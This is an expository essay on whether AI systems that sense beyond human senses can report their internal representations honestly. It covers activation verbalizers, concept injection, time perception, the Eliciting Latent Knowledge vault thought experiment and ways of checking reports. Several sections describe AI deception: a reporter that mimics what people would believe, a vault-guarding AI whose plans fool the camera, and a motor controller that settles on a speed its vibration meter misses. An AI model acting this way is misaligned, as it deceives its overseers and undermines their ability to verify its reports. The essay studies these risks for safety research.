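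In a test on 250 one-sentence medical summaries, the new method invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for the earlier verbalizers. It gave the right name only 3% of the time and mostly left names out. Omitting a name is much safer than inventing one for a reader who might act on the answer, but it does not recover the missing information. The extra training also lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, no better than answering without any information about the patient.

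Dingeto proposes changing the target model. During training, simple classifiers attached to the model's activations push it to keep chosen facts easy to read. In a small language model, a new verbalizer's claims about which words had appeared in the text were then true about 45% of the time, compared with 6% without the extra training. A probe was more reliable, ranking a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, so it could be used to check the verbalizer. Developers of a motor monitor could use this method to keep bearing temperature readable. However, the method works only for facts chosen in advance, and it doesn't show whether the model uses what its activations store.

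### Asking the network itself

A network that can already produce language might not need a separate verbalizer. Gemma could describe some of the new words researchers had trained into it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that unmodified models can describe their own activations to some extent. It is hard to tell whether such a self-description reports an internal state or is a plausible guess based on the conversation.

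Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in 2025 with an experiment called concept injection. The experimenter adds the activation pattern for a concept to a model while it handles something unrelated, then asks whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. The experimenter knows the correct answer, and the conversation gives no hint of it. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and named the concept about one time in five under the most favourable settings.

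A correct answer is good evidence that the planted pattern influenced the report, because a model that guessed would rarely name the right concept among thousands. Silence means much less. Suppose that half of all trials contain a planted concept, and that a model notices one in five and never raises a false alarm. After it reports noticing nothing, the chance that a concept was present is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

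which is barely below the 50% it started from. An engineer could not take "I notice nothing unusual" as a sign that nothing unusual was there. Planted concepts are also artificial, and success with a concept that has an English name does not show that a model could report a pattern that has none.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to use a verbalizer instead of asking the model directly. A model that is asked can draw new inferences from the whole conversation, so its answer may describe something it worked out only in response to the question. It might also answer dishonestly. A verbalizer receives a single activation and is rewarded for conveying what it contains, which makes dishonesty less likely. But Li and colleagues found that a verbalizer can still add knowledge of its own, so its description may be inaccurate.

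### From language models to sensors

All the verbalizer studies described here targeted language models that read text. Such models' representations come largely from human writing, so English is likely to have words for much of what they contain. The representations of an encoder trained only on heat or event-camera data would be harder to put into words.

The first obstacle to reading out an AI's representation of a vibrating motor is the lack of text. Anthropic's method begins with summaries of text that the target model has read, and the method of Zhao and colleagues rebuilds that text, but a motor's vibrations come with none. Developers could use captions, but a caption mentions only what its writer already had words for. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that ranks candidate phrases by how well each matches an activation. This limits invention, but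 the method uses the source text to produce the candidates, so it has the same problem.

The verbalizer would also have to read the activations of a very different network. Li and colleagues found this difficult even between two language models. A verbalizer built from Llama scored 41% to 84% on Llama's activations, while one built from Ministral scored 0% to 20% on the same activations. Zhao and colleagues later did much better by adding a component that converts one model's activations for use by another. With it, a small Qwen model recovered slightly more from Llama's activations than Llama itself did. The connector in a vision-language model already performs a similar conversion for images, so differences between networks may not be a lasting obstacle.

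The reconstruction score would work for any sensor because it compares lists of numbers and needs no human labels. It could in principle reward a verbalizer for distinguishing two tremors that nobody has named. Since English has no word for either, the verbalizer might come to write "purring" for one and "humming" for the other, regardless of how the tremors sounded. This would be a private code by Dingeto's standard, but if the verbalizer used the words consistently, engineers could learn them like any new words. They would need to see recordings of both tremors on a display and try the words on motors the verbalizer had never encountered.

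However, a faint tremor would add little to the variance, so mentioning it might barely raise the verbalizer's reconstruction score. Developers could give small signals more weight, but they would have to decide which ones. They would have an advantage over people who study language models because they can change the motor. If the description changes from "humming" to "purring" each time they loosen a mounting bolt, they have evidence about what "purring" refers to that does not depend on the reconstruction score.

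## Describing events that are too fast or too slow for people

A tremor that lasts 400 microseconds is over long before the system can produce the word "purring", even if an engineer knows what the system means by it. Differences in timescale cause three difficulties. Everyday words about time are suited to the spans that people notice. Describing a fast event takes longer than the event itself, so the description has to leave most of the event out and may come too late to act on. The system may also misjudge how much time has passed.

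### Observers who live faster or slower

In a lecture of 1860, the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer imagined people who lived a thousand times faster than we do but had as many impressions in a lifetime. A life of eighty years would last 29 days. These people could follow a bullet in flight, but many would die without seeing a change of season. To people who lived a thousand times slower than we do, a year would seem to last less than nine hours, and they would see plants shoot up and wither. To people who lived a million times slower, the sun would look like a glowing band across the sky.

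The biologist Jakob von Uexküll later described time as a chain of "moment-signs", the smallest units of time a subject can experience. *The Kantian background of Uexküll's notions of time and space* explains that he compared them to the blank frames of a film. Real animals differ in how finely they divide time, though by much less than von Baer's factor of a thousand. *Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light* collects measurements from 81 species of the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. They range from 6.7 flashes a second for the cane toad to 400 for the black fire beetle. Most recorded the eye's electrical response, which shows what the eye can follow but not what the animal perceives.

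### How finely people perceive time

In *The speed of sight*, Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) had 88 adults look at a flashing LED through a dark tube. The fastest flicker participants could detect 80% of the time averaged 49.6 flashes a second and ranged from 34 to 61. *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* mentions reports of people distinguishing flicker from steady light at 500 flashes a second under other conditions, perhaps because their eyes were sweeping across an edge in the image.

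People need a longer gap to tell which of two events came first than to notice that there were two. According to *Event timing in human vision*, listeners notice that two clicks, one in each ear, are not simultaneous when they are 2 to 3 milliseconds apart. The smallest noticeable gap is about 20 to 30 milliseconds for touch and 50 to 60 for sight. To report the order reliably, people typically need a gap of 20 to 60 milliseconds in all the senses, according to *Resting-state fMRI functional connectivity of the left temporal parietal junction*.

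Estimates of the span people feel as "now" vary widely. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel put it at about three seconds, while others have proposed roughly a tenth of a second. *The perceived present* argues that the shortest gap a person can detect does not settle how long "now" lasts, since published thresholds range from under one millisecond to over 100 milliseconds with no obvious peak.

People can also respond to the order of two events without being able to report it. Poncelet and Giersch (2015), in *Tracking Visual Events in Time in the Absence of Time Perception*, showed volunteers two empty squares, either at the same time or 17 milliseconds apart. People generally judge events that close together to be simultaneous, yet the order of the squares affected how quickly the volunteers then responded to a target in one of them. A person's report can therefore omit timing that her brain has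 registered, much as a vision-language model's answer can omit a colour that its activations represent.

### Words that assume a human scale

An engineer would call the light from a fluorescent lamp steady, although on a 50 Hz electricity supply it flickers 100 times a second. An event camera can record that flicker. "Steady" accurately describes what the engineer sees but not what the camera records, because whether a light is steady depends on the timescale, which the word doesn't specify.

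"Sudden" has the same problem. A bearing that warms by ten degrees in a minute warms suddenly by her standards, but it hardly changes from one microsecond to the next. "Then" can mislead in another way. If the motor's casing jolts and hits a bracket 0.9 milliseconds later, the system could truthfully say "the casing jolts, then hits the bracket", but she would see a single event and might think the system had invented the sequence.

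Units of time solve most of this problem. An AI could say, "The casing hits the bracket 0.9 milliseconds after it jolts, too soon for anyone to see the difference." This is accurate, and a listener would know what to expect. This is the easiest of the three difficulties because people already have a scale for time, as they do for temperature.

A system that uses everyday words instead may also repeat human feelings about time. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, asked 60 people and 14 language models to compare pairs of short stories about events of equal length. In one pair, a woman spends an evening either doing household tasks or watching a ceiling fan. In comparisons of this kind, people said the empty evening felt longer to the character 70% of the time, and the models said so 84% of the time. Across all the time illusions tested, the models chose the answer that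 psychologists would predict 17 percentage points more often than people did. If a system says that a motor paused "for a long time", it may be predicting how long the pause would feel to a person, and exaggerating that feeling, without having measured the pause.

### Three million microseconds in one sentence

Suppose that the motor turns 25 times a second and that a crack in the bearing's outer ring jolts the casing 90 times a second, whenever a ball rolls over it. The system needs about three seconds to say "The casing is jolting 90 times a second because the outer ring is cracked." In that time, the motor turns 75 times and the casing jolts 270 times. If the system instead announced the time of each jolt, at three seconds apiece, it would need 13 and a half minutes to report those 270 jolts.

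A useful account of the jolts gives their rate, their cause and the order in which the parts moved. The rate matches how often balls pass a fixed point on the outer ring, which is evidence that the crack is in that ring. The order helps rule out other explanations. If the bracket had moved before the casing, the engineer would need to inspect whatever the bracket is attached to. The account leaves out the exact time of each jolt, the shape of its trace and the small differences between jolts.

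She can usually do without those details, but an average can hide an exception. If one of the 270 jolts was twice as strong as the rest, the system should mention it. The system also shouldn't claim more precision than its sensor has, since a five-microsecond difference between two of an event camera's time stamps may not reliably show which movement came first.

The cause is the least certain part of the account, because the sensor recorded times and positions and the system inferred the crack from them. Even if one movement always follows the other, something else may cause both, so the engineer would still have to open the bearing to check.

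### Reports that come too late

A system that senses changes in microseconds may still take seconds to answer. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 50 tasks in games and imitation websites, such as steering a moving snake or bidding in a live auction. When the game or website paused while the model worked, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks at high reasoning effort. When it kept running, they completed 14% and 24%. The best result for any model without the pauses was 44%.

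Slow computers could explain some of the loss, so Tang and colleagues also used a simulated clock that advanced according to how much text the model generated, including its reasoning:

delay in seconds = tokens generated ÷ 64

A token is a word or a piece of one. On this clock, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 34%. Both rates were still less than half of what the models achieved when time was paused. People acted about every 0.87 seconds on average and completed 72% of the games, while the best model completed 31.7%. The models did better than people on the websites, where the best model completed 52.2% and people completed 7.3%, perhaps because the models could take in detailed instructions faster.

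A system that generates 64 tokens a second would take ten seconds to produce 640 tokens of reasoning about a jolt, and the motor would turn another 250 times before the system answered. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) points out that an action that suited the situation when the system observed it may be useless by the time the system acts. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) found that combining quick reactions with slower planning worked better than either alone as tasks became harder and time became shorter.

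For the motor, a simple program could cut the power within milliseconds and a language model could explain the decision afterwards. But the language model would be explaining a decision it did not make. Unless the program records what triggered it, the language model can only guess, and it might give the wrong reason for the shutdown even if the motor really was failing.

### The flash crash of 2010

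People have already had to explain events driven largely by machines trading with one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published preliminary findings 12 days later. Their main report came out on 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

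According to the report, a mutual fund's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. During one period of 14 seconds, they exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price steadied and then rose.

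Like a good report on the motor, this account gives the order, rate and cause of events. The dispute that followed was mostly about the cause. CME, which runs the futures exchange, replied that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while they were being executed, and that the fund sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader whom the regulators' report had not mentioned, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

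Though the investigators had detailed trading records and almost five months to study them, their explanation was still open to challenge. If a system explains a fast event within seconds, its account of the cause deserves at least as much doubt, even when its times are exact. But the five-second pause took effect before anyone had explained the event.

### Changes that take years

Other changes are too slow for a person to notice, even after watching all day. If one of the motor's bearings grew warmer than its twin by half a degree a year, the difference after four years would be two degrees, slightly more than the 1.8 °C between a faulty and a healthy bearing in the measurement mentioned earlier. No engineer would feel the difference, and changes in load and weather would hide it from anyone who compared only two readings.

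Averages can reveal a slow drift in the temperature difference between two bearings. If the daily difference varies at random with a standard deviation of 3 °C, an average over 365 independent days has a standard deviation of only 3/√365 ≈ 0.16 °C. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.22 °C, so a drift of half a degree would begin to show after one year and be clear after two. In practice, detection would take longer because neighbouring days tend to be alike.

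A system can describe a four-year change in a few seconds: "The left bearing has warmed by two degrees relative to the right one in four years." It still has to choose what to include, and the choice of comparison matters most. The apparent warming could also come from drift in the thermal camera or from weathering that changed the emissivity of one bearing's surface, so the system would need records of calibration and repairs as well as of temperature.

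Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, when the concentration was about 315 parts per million. It has since passed 420. In the early years, it rose and fell by several parts per million with the seasons but increased by less than one part per million from year to year. The sentence "Carbon dioxide has risen by about a third since 1958" is easy to understand, although nobody could have sensed the change. Scientists needed other evidence to find the cause, including measurements of carbon isotopes.

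### Whether language models know how much time has passed

The system that reports on the motor also has to keep track of its own time. A language model reads and writes tokens, and nothing in them shows how many seconds have passed unless somebody includes a clock reading. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, proposed that models infer time from the amount of text:

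time = number of tokens × seconds per token

Researchers gave six models 300 pairs of dialogues and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. From the text alone, the models were right 66.8% to 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers stated how many tokens each reply contained, accuracy rose to between 92.7% and 100%.

This is weak evidence of a sense of time, because the instructions said that one model had written all the replies at a constant speed, so the models being tested only had to work out which reply was longer. In a harder version, time stamps showed that the longer reply had taken less time. Two models trained to reason at length followed the time stamps and scored at least 98%, but the other four scored between 26.8% and 82.5%.

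Models do worse when they have to give a duration in seconds. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long they would take on each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models underestimated the durations, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the real times. On 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice. This suggests it was judging by difficulty, though 11 pairs are very few and the other three models scored close to chance.

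Estimating durations afterward was no easier. GPT-4o's estimates were 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for ten-minute jobs using software tools.

Newer systems do better, but mostly by finding clues. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 as agents, which could use software tools to carry out tasks. The agents forecast their own running times on 222 tasks. Their forecasts were typically off by factors of 2.9, 3.8 and 2.6 respectively, and were usually too high.

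The researchers also asked the agents how long each of 23 finished tasks had taken. When Sol had the full record of the session, its typical error was a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed time stamps and other time cues from the record, Sol's error grew to 5.38, and the errors of the other two agents reached about 2.6. The agents had evidently been using these cues to work out the time. Most of the extra error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions, and on the remaining tasks all three agents stayed within a factor of about two.

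### What a clock repairs

An agent also has to notice the time that passes between messages. If the engineer asks about the bearing, goes to lunch and then asks whether it is still hot, the system needs to take a new reading. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with conversations in 76 settings, from stock prices to published regulations. They varied the delay before the last question, and people judged whether the agent should answer from what it already knew or look the information up again. Their score is

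½ × (share of necessary look-ups made + share of unnecessary look-ups avoided)

so an agent that always looked things up would score 50%, as would one that never did.

Without time stamps, most of the 18 models scored close to 50%, and the best scored slightly above 55%. Adding a time stamp to every message helped some of them, but none reached 65%. With time stamps, most models looked things up more often, whether or not they needed to. In one family of models, fewer than 4% of the passages of written reasoning contained a time stamp, so these models may often have ignored the time stamps. Reminding models to consider elapsed time made little difference, but training small open models on examples of the right decision improved their performance substantially.

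*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to choose actions that depended on elapsed time, such as whether to refresh stored data. The researchers fed the number of seconds directly into the model's activations, and it chose correctly in 93% of cases. Accuracy fell to 55% without the time and to 33% when times were shuffled between questions, so the model was clearly using the number. Training the model with the time written in the prompt instead worked better, at 99%. On a type of problem left out of training, the model that received the time through its activations got only about half the answers right.

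A clock therefore supplies the missing information, but a model may also need training to act on it. An agent that only has to state a duration needs less help. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave their agents a tool that reported elapsed time, the agents' estimates became almost exact. For simple rules, such as "take a new reading after five minutes", Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary software. For the motor, software could add the age of each measurement to the report, such as "71 °C, measured 48 minutes ago", so that the engineer can judge whether the reading is recent enough.

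### Replay, plots and sound

If the system can replay a fast event slowly, an engineer doesn't have to rely on a description in words. To see the casing jolt before it hits the bracket, she needs the recording slowed 22 to 67 times, which stretches the gap from 0.9 milliseconds to between 20 and 60. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) describes slow-motion video filmed at 1,000 or more frames a second and played at 30. Filming at 1,000 slows events about 33 times, but the frames are a millisecond apart, so the jolt and the impact might fall in the same frame. An event camera's recording could be slowed a thousand times, von Baer's factor, and the gap would last nearly a second. One second of recording would then take almost 17 minutes to watch, so the system would have to pick out a single jolt to show her.

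Slow motion can also mislead. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Eugene Caruso and colleagues found that people who watched footage of a real killing in slow motion were more likely to think it intentional than people who watched it at normal speed. This was partly because the attacker seemed to have had longer to act, even when viewers knew how much time had really passed. Showing the footage at both speeds reduced the effect but did not remove it.

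Vision-language models can misread replays too. *Seeing Fast and Slow* reports that they often misjudge playback speed, so a model describing a slowed recording might call a violent jolt gradual. According to *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), such models usually sample only one or two frames a second, so slowing a recording would let them catch more of a fast event. But slowing a recording also makes it longer, and *Moment-Video* (2026), which tests models on brief events, found that accuracy generally falls as clips get longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 41% of questions correctly for clips of 5 to 10 seconds and under 5% for clips longer than three minutes, although few clips were that long. A model would probably do better with a short replay of the right moment than with a long one.

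Hearing has the finest timing of the senses. If the system played the jolt and the impact as clicks at a tenth of their real speed, the clicks would be 9 milliseconds apart. The engineer would hear two clicks but probably could not tell which came first. Sound works better for conveying how often the jolts happen. Ninety jolts a second make a low buzz, and she could keep her eyes on the machine and still hear the pitch rise if the jolts became more frequent.

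A plot is the best aid for showing the order of events, because it turns time into distance. The jolt appears to the left of the impact, and she can study the trace for as long as she likes. The same kind of plot can show 11 milliseconds of vibration or four years of drift, provided its axis is labelled. It does not show the cause, so she still needs the sentence about the cracked ring. If the system plots only the jolts that fit its explanation, the plot will mislead her as much as the sentence would, so she should be able to open the stored recording and choose another stretch of time.

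## The view that such reports could not be trusted, and how people might check them

An engineer who doubts a jolt shown on a plot can look for it in the stored recording. She can't check the system's claim this way when it tells her that a pattern in the recording means the bearing is cracking, if only the system can read the pattern. Skeptics expect this problem to be usual with machines that sense more than people do, and they doubt that training a machine to give good answers would make its answers trustworthy. Their strongest argument comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit.

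### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI includes a predictor, which uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI carries out actions whose predicted videos look good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

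The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict that video correctly, because the tampering is why the camera will keep showing a diamond. The owners could protect themselves by asking "Is the diamond still in the room?" if they could get the answer that the predictor's representation supports. To get it, they add a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's activations. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers will also match what the predictor represents in cases people cannot judge.

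This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. If a thief has taken the diamond and fooled the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The human simulator can give this wrong answer without intending to deceive anyone, because the training rewarded it for predicting how people label cases.

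### Why both reporters score the same

Suppose developers train a reporter for the motor on cases that engineers labelled using a thermometer and their ears. The system also has an event camera, which picks up a tremor too faint for the engineers to notice.

| Motor | What the system represents | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and noisy | Worn bearing | "Worn" | "Worn" |
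| Cool and quiet, no tremor | Sound bearing | "Sound" | "Sound" |
| Cool and quiet, faint tremor | Cracking bearing | "Cracking" | "Sound" |

The engineers can correctly label only the motors without the hidden tremor, and on those the two reporters give the same answers. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on the labelled cases, so

loss(direct translator) = loss(human simulator)

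however many such motors the developers add. Mistakes in the labels break the tie in the wrong direction. If misleading evidence causes the engineers to mislabel 3 motors out of 1,000, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 997.

Each sense that people lack adds more cases they cannot label. If the machine distinguishes eight kinds of tremor in motors that all seem cool and quiet to the engineers, they can only label all eight "healthy". Sharing the raw data may not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that measures distances with laser pulses (lidar) and streams the data to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone but cannot interpret it, so the drone may identify the shapes around it much better than the operator can.

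The vault involves a further danger that a motor monitor might not. The AI there chooses actions by how good the result will look, so its search tends to find the cases that fool people. A system that only watches a motor would encounter such cases by chance. But if it also controlled the motor's speed, and its developers rewarded it for low readings on the engineers' vibration meter, it might settle on a speed at which the meter missed the vibration.

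### How likely a human simulator is

Equal scores do not show which reporter training would produce, and Christiano and colleagues say the answer is not obvious. Their method looks for the worst case. One researcher proposes a way to train the reporter, another looks for any plausible situation in which it would fail, and a single such situation is enough to reject the proposal. Their argument therefore shows that the methods they considered are not guaranteed to work, but it leaves open whether existing systems are human simulators.

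An optimist could answer that the direct translator is simpler, because it only has to look up what the predictor already represents, while a human simulator needs a model of how people reason. Developers could then favour honesty by penalizing complicated reporters. Christiano and colleagues reply that the human simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, whereas translation gets more complicated the more the machine's concepts differ from human ones. To say how many people are in a room, a translator might start from solid bodies, molecules, atoms or physical fields, and its job gets harder at each step from bodies to fields.

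By this reasoning, the danger is smallest for claims such as "the bearing is hot", which need little translation. It is greatest for patterns that people have no concept for, which are also the patterns where an unfamiliar sense would be most useful.

Researchers have tested whether training on easy cases carries over to hard ones, with mixed results. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), chess models trained on puzzles that are easy for people did well on easy puzzles but underperformed on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that a model prompted with third-grade problems did almost as well on college problems as a model prompted with college problems. The tasks and methods differ, so both findings can be right. But the researchers needed known answers to score the hard questions, and an engineer would have none for a tremor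 that only the machine can detect.

The chess paper also warns that a strong model can learn to imitate systematic errors in a weaker supervisor's labels, which is how a human simulator would behave.

### Later work on the problem

In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some solution would work even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Nobody appears to have found such a solution, and Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no feedback-based training method that depends only on how a system behaves is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that reports its beliefs and one that reports whatever its evaluators would accept may do equally well in training, in which case feedback on their answers gives no reason to prefer the honest one.

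The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It rules out only certainty, so ordinary training might still produce honest systems much of the time. It also does not cover methods that examine what happens inside the system.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model more honest using imperfect feedback. In each training example, they told the model how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they used the model with a description of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all. In one experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model had to say whether it was right. If the answer was wrong, the basic reward was 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 with the evaluator's suggestibility.

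Models trained this way agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. But three of the nine runs failed and kept the original model's habit of agreeing. The test was also much easier than the engineer's problem. Part of the training directly rewarded honesty, because honest answers earned more reward than agreement whenever s was below 1. The researchers could set that reward because they knew every sum. Nobody could do the same for a tremor that people cannot detect, and a model told to satisfy a perfectly strict engineer might still work out what she would conclude from her own evidence.

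### Checking with another instrument

The engineer does not have to rely on training alone, because she can check the motor with an instrument she already understands. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather station whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A system that simply repeated the readings would keep reporting calm weather, but observations from another station would expose the error.

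A vibration meter could do this for the motor. It would catch false claims about any tremor within its range, and the developers could use its readings to correct the labels. But retraining on the corrected labels might only produce a human simulator that predicts what an engineer with a vibration meter would believe. It would be right about everything the meter detects but could still be wrong about what the meter misses.

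Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat them all, and they think it would be dangerous and unstable for people to keep adding sensors to guard against their own AI. That worry is weaker for a system that cannot act on the motor. The more ordinary risk is that sensors share a fault. Two thermal cameras with the same wrong emissivity setting will give the same wrong temperature, so a contact thermometer is a better check than another camera.

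### Waiting for predictions to come true

Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had identified it by sight. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted place and found the planet about one degree away. People who could not follow the calculation had good reason to believe the result, because the astronomers had predicted the position in advance and were unlikely to have come so close by luck.

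The engineer could ask for similar predictions, such as "the left bearing will seize within three weeks", and keep a record. Suppose that the system makes 59 such predictions and all of them come true. If its real error rate were 5%, a run that long would have a probability of only

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

so she could be fairly confident that the error rate is lower, at least for similar motors and similar faults. The record would say much less about a new kind of motor, or about a fault that occurs once in 10,000 machines.

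A prediction is a useful test only if it would probably fail when the claim behind it is false. In the vault, the prediction that the camera will show a diamond comes true whether the diamond is real or fake. Likewise, the prediction that the bearing will seize may come true because the shaft is misaligned, even though the system blamed a cracked ring. The engineer would have to open the bearing to tell which was the cause.

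Acting on a warning can also remove the evidence of whether it was right. If she replaces the bearing at once, she will never learn whether it would have seized. She can still inspect the old one for cracks, or let a few spare motors run until they fail. Waiting will not help her if the system's claim has no consequence she could recognize even afterwards.

### Changing the motor

She could also create the fault herself. If she loosens a bolt or warms one bearing with a heater, she knows what has changed and can check whether the report changes to match. This should catch a system that gives the usual answer whatever its sensors pick up, or one that describes images it never received. She gets the result immediately and can repeat the test as often as she likes.

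The test can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, however, only if the person judging the report would miss the change. Christiano and colleagues consider a version in which a trusted operator sets up tricky situations and supplies the correct labels, while other people see only the video and the actions. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer.

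A better human simulator would pass because it could check all 100 weaknesses, as a very patient person might. It would fail only when the tampering relied on something that no person understands. The engineer's tests have the same limit, since she can loosen a bolt on purpose but doesn't know how to produce a tremor whose cause nobody knows.

Comparing reports across similar cases may reveal more. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for pairs of situations that are nearly identical, but where tampering is obvious in only one. An engineer could gradually strengthen the motor's tremor. A direct translator should start to mention it at about the point where the event camera detects it. If the report mentions the tremor only once she can feel it herself, the system may be reporting what she believes instead of what its sensor detects.

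A reporter could in principle learn to keep its story consistent across every comparison people make, and so pass this test too without being honest. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for that possibility far from watertight, and they leave open whether some consistency check would make honesty the easiest strategy.

### Asking several systems

Agreement between independently trained systems is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that two systems each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions about motors wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

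0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 98.8%

Now suppose they make the same mistake on 8% of the questions and each makes a separate mistake on another 2%. They are both right on 88%, so when they agree the chance that they are right is

0.88 / (0.88 + 0.08) ≈ 91.7%

which is hardly better than the 90% for one system alone.

Systems are likely to make the same errors when they learn from similar text, from captions written by the same language model, or from thermal images made by the same program. In Zhang's experiments with blurred photographs, for example, three vision-language models confidently made some of the same errors.

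Human simulators would be an extreme case. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor's representation and would produce nonsense if attached to another, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator works with many predictors because it uses only the evidence that a person would see. Several human simulators would therefore tend to agree with one another, most reliably on the false answers that people find convincing.

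Disagreement is more useful to the engineer than agreement. If one system reports a crack in a bearing and another reports none, at least one is wrong, and she knows which bearing to open.

### Looking inside the system

The impossibility theorem does not rule out methods that use a system's activations as well as its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested one such method. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), the researchers fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors only when the prompt contained the word "Bob", then trained probes on prompts without it. On prompts with "Bob", the probes could recover the correct answer even though the model's own answer was wrong.

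A probe trained on cases where a system's output is reliable can therefore work on cases where the output is unreliable. But the 2023 paper notes that its models could not generally produce output that was hard for people to evaluate. The probe for a motor would have to work on cases that nobody can label.

Such a probe faces the same ambiguity as the reporter. Its developers would train it on motors that engineers had labelled, and for those motors "the bearing is cracking" and "an engineer would believe the bearing is cracking" are either both true or both false. If the network represents both, the probe could learn either. Verbalizers do not need labels, but their descriptions can include invented details, so they do not resolve the ambiguity either.

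Developers might instead reward a reporter whose answers change whenever the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could cheat by treating the internal state as a random number and using it to choose among stories that fit the evidence people have. It might report a loose bolt for one tremor and an uneven load for another, even though the system represents neither. To rule this out, researchers need to show that a particular change inside the system leads to the corresponding change in the report. They can do this for states they know how to identify and alter, so this check also favours familiar concepts.

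### A self-driving car with human concepts built in

Designers could also make the system's decisions pass through concepts people already have. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional did this with the concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, which they published in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains how it fits into a planner, the neural network that turns camera and lidar data into a path for the car.

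1. The first part of the planner turns the sensor data into a summary of the car's surroundings.
2. CW-Net converts this summary into named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner has to use those concepts when it chooses the path.
4. A display shows the concepts to the person in the car.

An explanation produced after a decision may have had no influence on it, but the concepts CW-Net displayed helped to determine the car's path. Researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes. Tomov, who works for Motional and helped to lead the research, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that its driving ability was within 1% of that of leading planners.

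In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the reason. According to the display, the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, although there was none. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped again. This refuted the operator's explanation but did not by itself confirm the display's.

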